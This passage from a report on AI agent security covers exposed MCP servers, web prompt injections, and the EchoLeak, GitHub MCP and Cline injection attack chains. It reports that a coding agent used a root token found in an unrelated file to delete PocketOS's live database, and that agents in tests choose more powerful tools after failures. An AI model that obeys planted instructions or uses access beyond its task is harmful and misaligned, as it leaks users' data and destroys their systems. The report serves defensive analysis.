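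Most of the open servers the team sampled were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. But one was a company's customer database meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and addresses. The scan could not reach servers on private networks, where many companies would keep the mail and file servers for an office assistant.

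The team then tested 119 of the OAuth servers and found at least one flaw in each. On 114 of them, anyone could register a new client with any return address, as the attacker does in the confused deputy attack on a proxy server. The attacker would still need a user to click a link and approve the request. Users are more likely to do this if the consent page hides the return address, as it did on 72 servers.

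Those 119 servers are not typical of the 2,428 that used OAuth. The team could test only servers that register new clients automatically, and had to leave out 316 that companies had placed behind strict access controls. The excluded servers were probably among the better protected.

A smaller scan in July 2026, reported in *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026), also called the servers' tools. It confirmed 640 public servers over four runs and tested 414 of them. Padilla reports that 91.8% lacked OAuth and at one point describes these servers as unauthenticated, although some required a key or a fixed token. Only one run counted servers that required no credential at all, and it found 106 out of 464 (23%).

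Padilla also counted 687 tools that appeared, from their names and descriptions, to run commands on the server's machine without authentication. Some may be sandboxes that their owners opened deliberately. Restricting an agent's permissions would do little to protect the others, because an attacker can call them directly without deceiving a model.

The fall from 40% to 23% is not evidence of improvement, because the two studies found their servers in different ways and the population of servers changes quickly. Of the 464 servers in Padilla's third run, 193 had disappeared three days later.

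Excess permissions are harder to count than missing passwords. *We Urgently Need Privilege Management in MCP* (2025), an early attempt, analysed the source code of 2,562 MCP applications from one marketplace. Most of the calls it flagged used the network or the operating system, while 613 applications used files and 25 used memory directly. The paper treats all of these as threats, but some tools need such access, as a file server does to open files. To find excess permissions, a researcher would also need to know what each tool was for.

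### Agents inside companies

Outsiders cannot scan a company's internal agents, so most figures about them come from firms that sell security products. Alger (2026), in *Only 33% of AI Agents Provisioned With Least-Privilege Access*, reports on research by one such firm, Cequence Security, with Enterprise Management Associates. Only a third of agents had least-privilege access, and the rest had broader standing permissions. Yet 94% of respondents were confident that their agents had no more access than necessary. Both findings can be true only if many respondents consider broad standing access necessary.

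In a survey by the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, 47% of respondents had experienced a security incident involving an agent in the past year. Claw Times reports that Zenity, which sells security for agents, commissioned the survey of 445 IT and security professionals, and that 53% of organisations had seen agents exceed their intended permissions. These answers do not show how many incidents began with an attacker or caused damage.

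Okta's *Securing agentic AI* counted how security applications connect to Microsoft Copilot and found that 75% used static API keys and 5% used OAuth. Okta sells authorisation products, and its count covers only one kind of application.

Another vendor study covers people's permissions, which matter for agents that act with a user's access. Cyera's *96% of Enterprise Permissions Go Unused* (2026), joint research with the authorisation company Oso, covers 2.4 million workers and 3.6 billion permissions. Oso's *Least Privilege Research Report 2026* (2026) specifies that the 96% went unused over 90 days, and reports that 31% of workers could modify or delete sensitive data. Some of the unused permissions may still be necessary, such as those for annual tasks. But an AI assistant limited to an employee's permissions can still use access the employee has forgotten about.

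### Injections on public web pages

In a study published in April 2026, Google looked for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public web archive with monthly snapshots of two to three billion pages. Google used software to search for phrases typical of injections and its Gemini model to classify whether each match was suspicious in context, and people then checked the results. Most of the initial matches were harmless, because articles about prompt injection contain the same phrases.

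Many of the real injections were pranks or attempts to promote a business or keep AI systems away from a site. A few were meant to steal data or delete files, but most of these looked like experiments by individual site owners. Google found 32% more malicious injections in the February 2026 snapshot than in the November 2025 snapshot.

The increase suggests growing interest in these attacks, at least in the wordings Google searched for. Google gave no absolute numbers, so the count could have risen from 100 to 132 or from 10,000 to 13,200. The study also cannot measure harm, because a planted instruction does nothing until an agent reads and follows it. Common Crawl omits most social media and does not collect private email, so it would not contain the white text sent to the office assistant.

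In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), working with Giancarlo Pellegrino, searched 1.2 billion web addresses from the October 2025 archive and confirmed injections on 9,676 pages, or about one in 124,000. Site operators had placed about 80% of the injections themselves, often in parts of the page that visitors never see. When the team added results from two other search services, 54 templates accounted for 95% of cases.

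Khodayari and colleagues also tested whether the injections worked, by asking 13 models to summarise pages that contained them. When given plain text, the models followed the injected instructions in up to 8% of trials, and smaller models were the most vulnerable. The rate was about 1% or lower when the page's structure was preserved. The models had no tools, so the trials do not show how often an agent would carry out a harmful action.

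The security firm Forcepoint found similar injections on different websites. According to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*, Forcepoint took the shared templates as a sign of organised tooling, though neither company, Forcepoint or Google, found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns. The repetition could also come from people copying one another's text.

### EchoLeak

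EchoLeak was a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's mail and files. The security firm Aim Security built a working attack in January 2025 and reported it to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the steps:

1. An outsider sends an employee an email that reads like a request to a person. Microsoft's injection detector does not recognise it as an attack.
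2. The employee later asks Copilot about something confidential. Copilot retrieves the outsider's email along with internal material, and the model follows the instructions in the email.
3. Copilot's answer includes an image whose web address contains the confidential details. A filter that should remove outside links misses this one because it uses an unusual format.
4. The employee's software loads the image automatically. It would normally block an unknown website, but the request goes through a Microsoft Teams service on its list of permitted sites. That service contacts the attacker's server and passes on the details.

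The attack needed only a chat window that loaded images and Copilot's permission to read the employee's mail and files. It worked without the employee clicking on anything, even though Copilot could not send email by itself.

The system lacked an effective control on information flow, which could have kept the outsider's email away from confidential files or stopped an answer based on both from triggering a request to an outside server. Reddy and Gujral link the leak to two controls in SP 800-53, AC-4 (information flow) and SC-7 (boundary protection). Both already existed in 2025, but neither mentions images in an assistant's answers.

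Reddy and Gujral also cite AC-6, the least privilege control, because Copilot brought untrusted email into an internal context. This match is less convincing, since Copilot read only what the employee herself could read.

EchoLeak was a demonstration, and Microsoft reported no evidence that anyone had used it in a real attack. The company fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, a month before the details became public.

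### The GitHub MCP exploit

Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an attack on an agent connected to GitHub, the case Willison used to illustrate the lethal trifecta. The user has several private code repositories and a public one, where anyone can open an issue to report a problem. An attacker opens an issue that contains hidden instructions. When the user asks the agent to look through the open issues, the agent follows those instructions, reads the private repositories and publishes information from them in the public one.

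Invariant Labs tested the attack on Claude 4 Opus, which was new at the time, using demonstration repositories, so no real user lost data. The agent revealed the names of private projects, the user's plan to move to South America, and a salary.

The agent could read the private repositories because the server worked through the user's account, as heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server* explains. A token limited to the public repository would have prevented the leak. OWASP's 2025 advice on excessive permissions already called for this kind of limit, as did AC-6 for the federal systems it covered, but neither was binding on an ordinary developer.

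A developer who also uses the agent for private code would need broader access. Invariant Labs therefore proposes limiting an agent to one repository per session. This would stop the leak even with a broad token, but it would block legitimate tasks that involve two repositories. The company sells software that enforces such rules, so it has a commercial interest in the proposal.

By default, Claude Desktop, the application in the test, asks the user to approve each tool call. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports that careful checking would prevent the attack, but that the researchers suspected many users choose "always allow". GitHub could not fix the problem by correcting a bug, because its server was doing what the agent's permissions allowed.

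### The Cline release

Cline is an open-source coding agent. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added another agent, based on Claude, to sort new issues on GitHub. The security researcher adnanthekhan reported in *Clinejection* that anyone with a GitHub account could trigger this agent by opening an issue, and that the issue's title went straight into the model's prompt. The agent could run commands, edit files and browse the web.

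Although Cline's maintainers had restricted the agent's GitHub token, commands run by the agent could still tamper with stored files that a separate nightly release job later reused. That job's credentials could publish both the nightly releases and the version of Cline that ordinary users install. An attacker could therefore use an issue title to gain control of a software update.

adnanthekhan reported the flaw on 1 January 2026 and made several more attempts to reach Cline without a useful response, although the company advertised its SOC 2 compliance. He published the details on 9 February. Cline removed the workflow that day and replaced its publishing credentials, but deleted the wrong token and left an exposed one active. The next day, an anonymous person claimed to have working credentials. Cline told the researcher that it had revoked all the old ones.

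On 17 February, somebody used the remaining token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool that installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, without the user's consent. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads in the eight hours before Cline withdrew the release. One machine can download a package more than once, so the number of affected machines may be lower than the 4,000 in the title.

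This incident harmed people by giving them software they had not asked for, with extensive access to their computers. Malicious software with the same access could have done much more harm, but the AI Incident Database reports that Cline described OpenClaw as non-malicious and found no evidence that user data had been exposed.

The attacker certainly used the stolen token, but how they got it is less certain. *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* identifies a real issue whose title contained an injection copied from the researcher's public test. adnanthekhan also found signs of tampering in the nightly release job and considered the issue-sorting agent the most obvious way in, but could not confirm that the attacker used it.

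The main missing control was a restriction on the agent's tools, since sorting issues does not require permission to run arbitrary commands. OWASP's advice on excessive functionality and CM-7 in SP 800-53 already covered this. Separate credentials for nightly and public releases would have limited the damage further.

### A deletion with no attacker

Least privilege also protects against an agent's own mistakes. PocketOS makes reservation and payment software for car rental companies. On 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing changes. According to the AI Incident Database's *PocketOS* entry, the agent used a broadly scoped API token to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's cloud provider. The volume held the live database and its backups.

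Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* describes the credential as a root token, which carries full authority. The agent reportedly found it in a file unrelated to its task after running into a problem with its own credentials. Somebody had created the token to manage web addresses, but Railway also accepted it for deleting live data.

No outsider had planted an instruction, so even a model that resisted every prompt injection could have made this mistake. A token limited to web addresses would have prevented the deletion, as would a rule requiring human approval. Backups stored elsewhere would have made recovery easier.

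AC-6 and OWASP's advice on excessive permissions both covered the token. A week later, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners published joint guidance that recommends human approval for deleting important records.

The harm was partly reversible. Crane, the founder of PocketOS, writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of his customers cannot operate without the company's software. According to a press report in the AI Incident Database (2026), the incident ended well with Railway's help.

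Tests suggest other agents may behave similarly when something goes wrong. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) gave eleven models tasks they could complete with a less powerful tool. Most models sometimes chose a more powerful tool anyway, and did so considerably more often after a tool failed.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested whether agents choose better when they know how powerful each tool is, using eight models and 544 scenarios. In the model that improved most, adding this information to tool descriptions halved the rate of over-privileged choices, a drop of 19.3 percentage points. Irrelevant information in the same format had no such effect. On most models, however, the privilege information mainly delayed the move to a stronger tool until the standard ones had failed. It would therefore not reliably have protected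 PocketOS, whose agent had already run into trouble.

### Which failures did guidance cover?

The table groups the main failures by the guidance available at the time. Much of that guidance was voluntary, so "not followed" does not mean anyone broke a law or contract.

| Failure | Guidance at the time | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone could query a company's customer database | General security controls required access checks | Not followed |
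| Cline's issue-sorting agent could run commands for strangers | OWASP advised removing tools that a task does not need | Not followed |
| PocketOS's agent could use a token with full authority | AC-6 and OWASP called for narrower permissions | Not followed |
| One GitHub session could reach public and private code | Least privilege limited access to what the task needed, but did not define a task | Too vague |
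| Copilot's answer could send data out through an image | AC-4 required approved information flows, but left the rules to each organisation | Too vague |
| Copilot mixed an outsider's instructions with confidential text | No standard required software to track information through a model | None |
| Agents choose stronger tools after a failure | SP 800-53 limited what a program could use, not how a model chose among permitted tools | None |

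The first group would be the easiest to fix, but the company that suffered could not always have made the fix itself. If Railway offered no narrower token, PocketOS could only have kept the broad one where the agent would not find it. Padilla makes a similar argument about open MCP servers, blaming the protocol for making OAuth optional and its software kits for producing open servers by default. He wants authentication to be on unless developers deliberately turn it off. An open demonstration server breaks no MCP rule, so only servers with something to protect belong in the first group.

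In both incidents that harmed users, nobody had followed the relevant guidance. The two demonstrations exposed gaps that are harder to close. Two incidents are too few to establish a pattern, but attackers have little reason to develop anything as elaborate as EchoLeak while simpler attacks still work.

More precise wording could fix some of the vague guidance. A standard could tell operators to define each task before issuing a token, or to treat automatically loaded images as outgoing messages. The final group needs new requirements. FIDES and CaMeL show that software can track information through a model, though agents using them often leave tasks unfinished. To test tool choice, an assessor could make the permitted tool fail and check whether the agent then tries a more powerful one.
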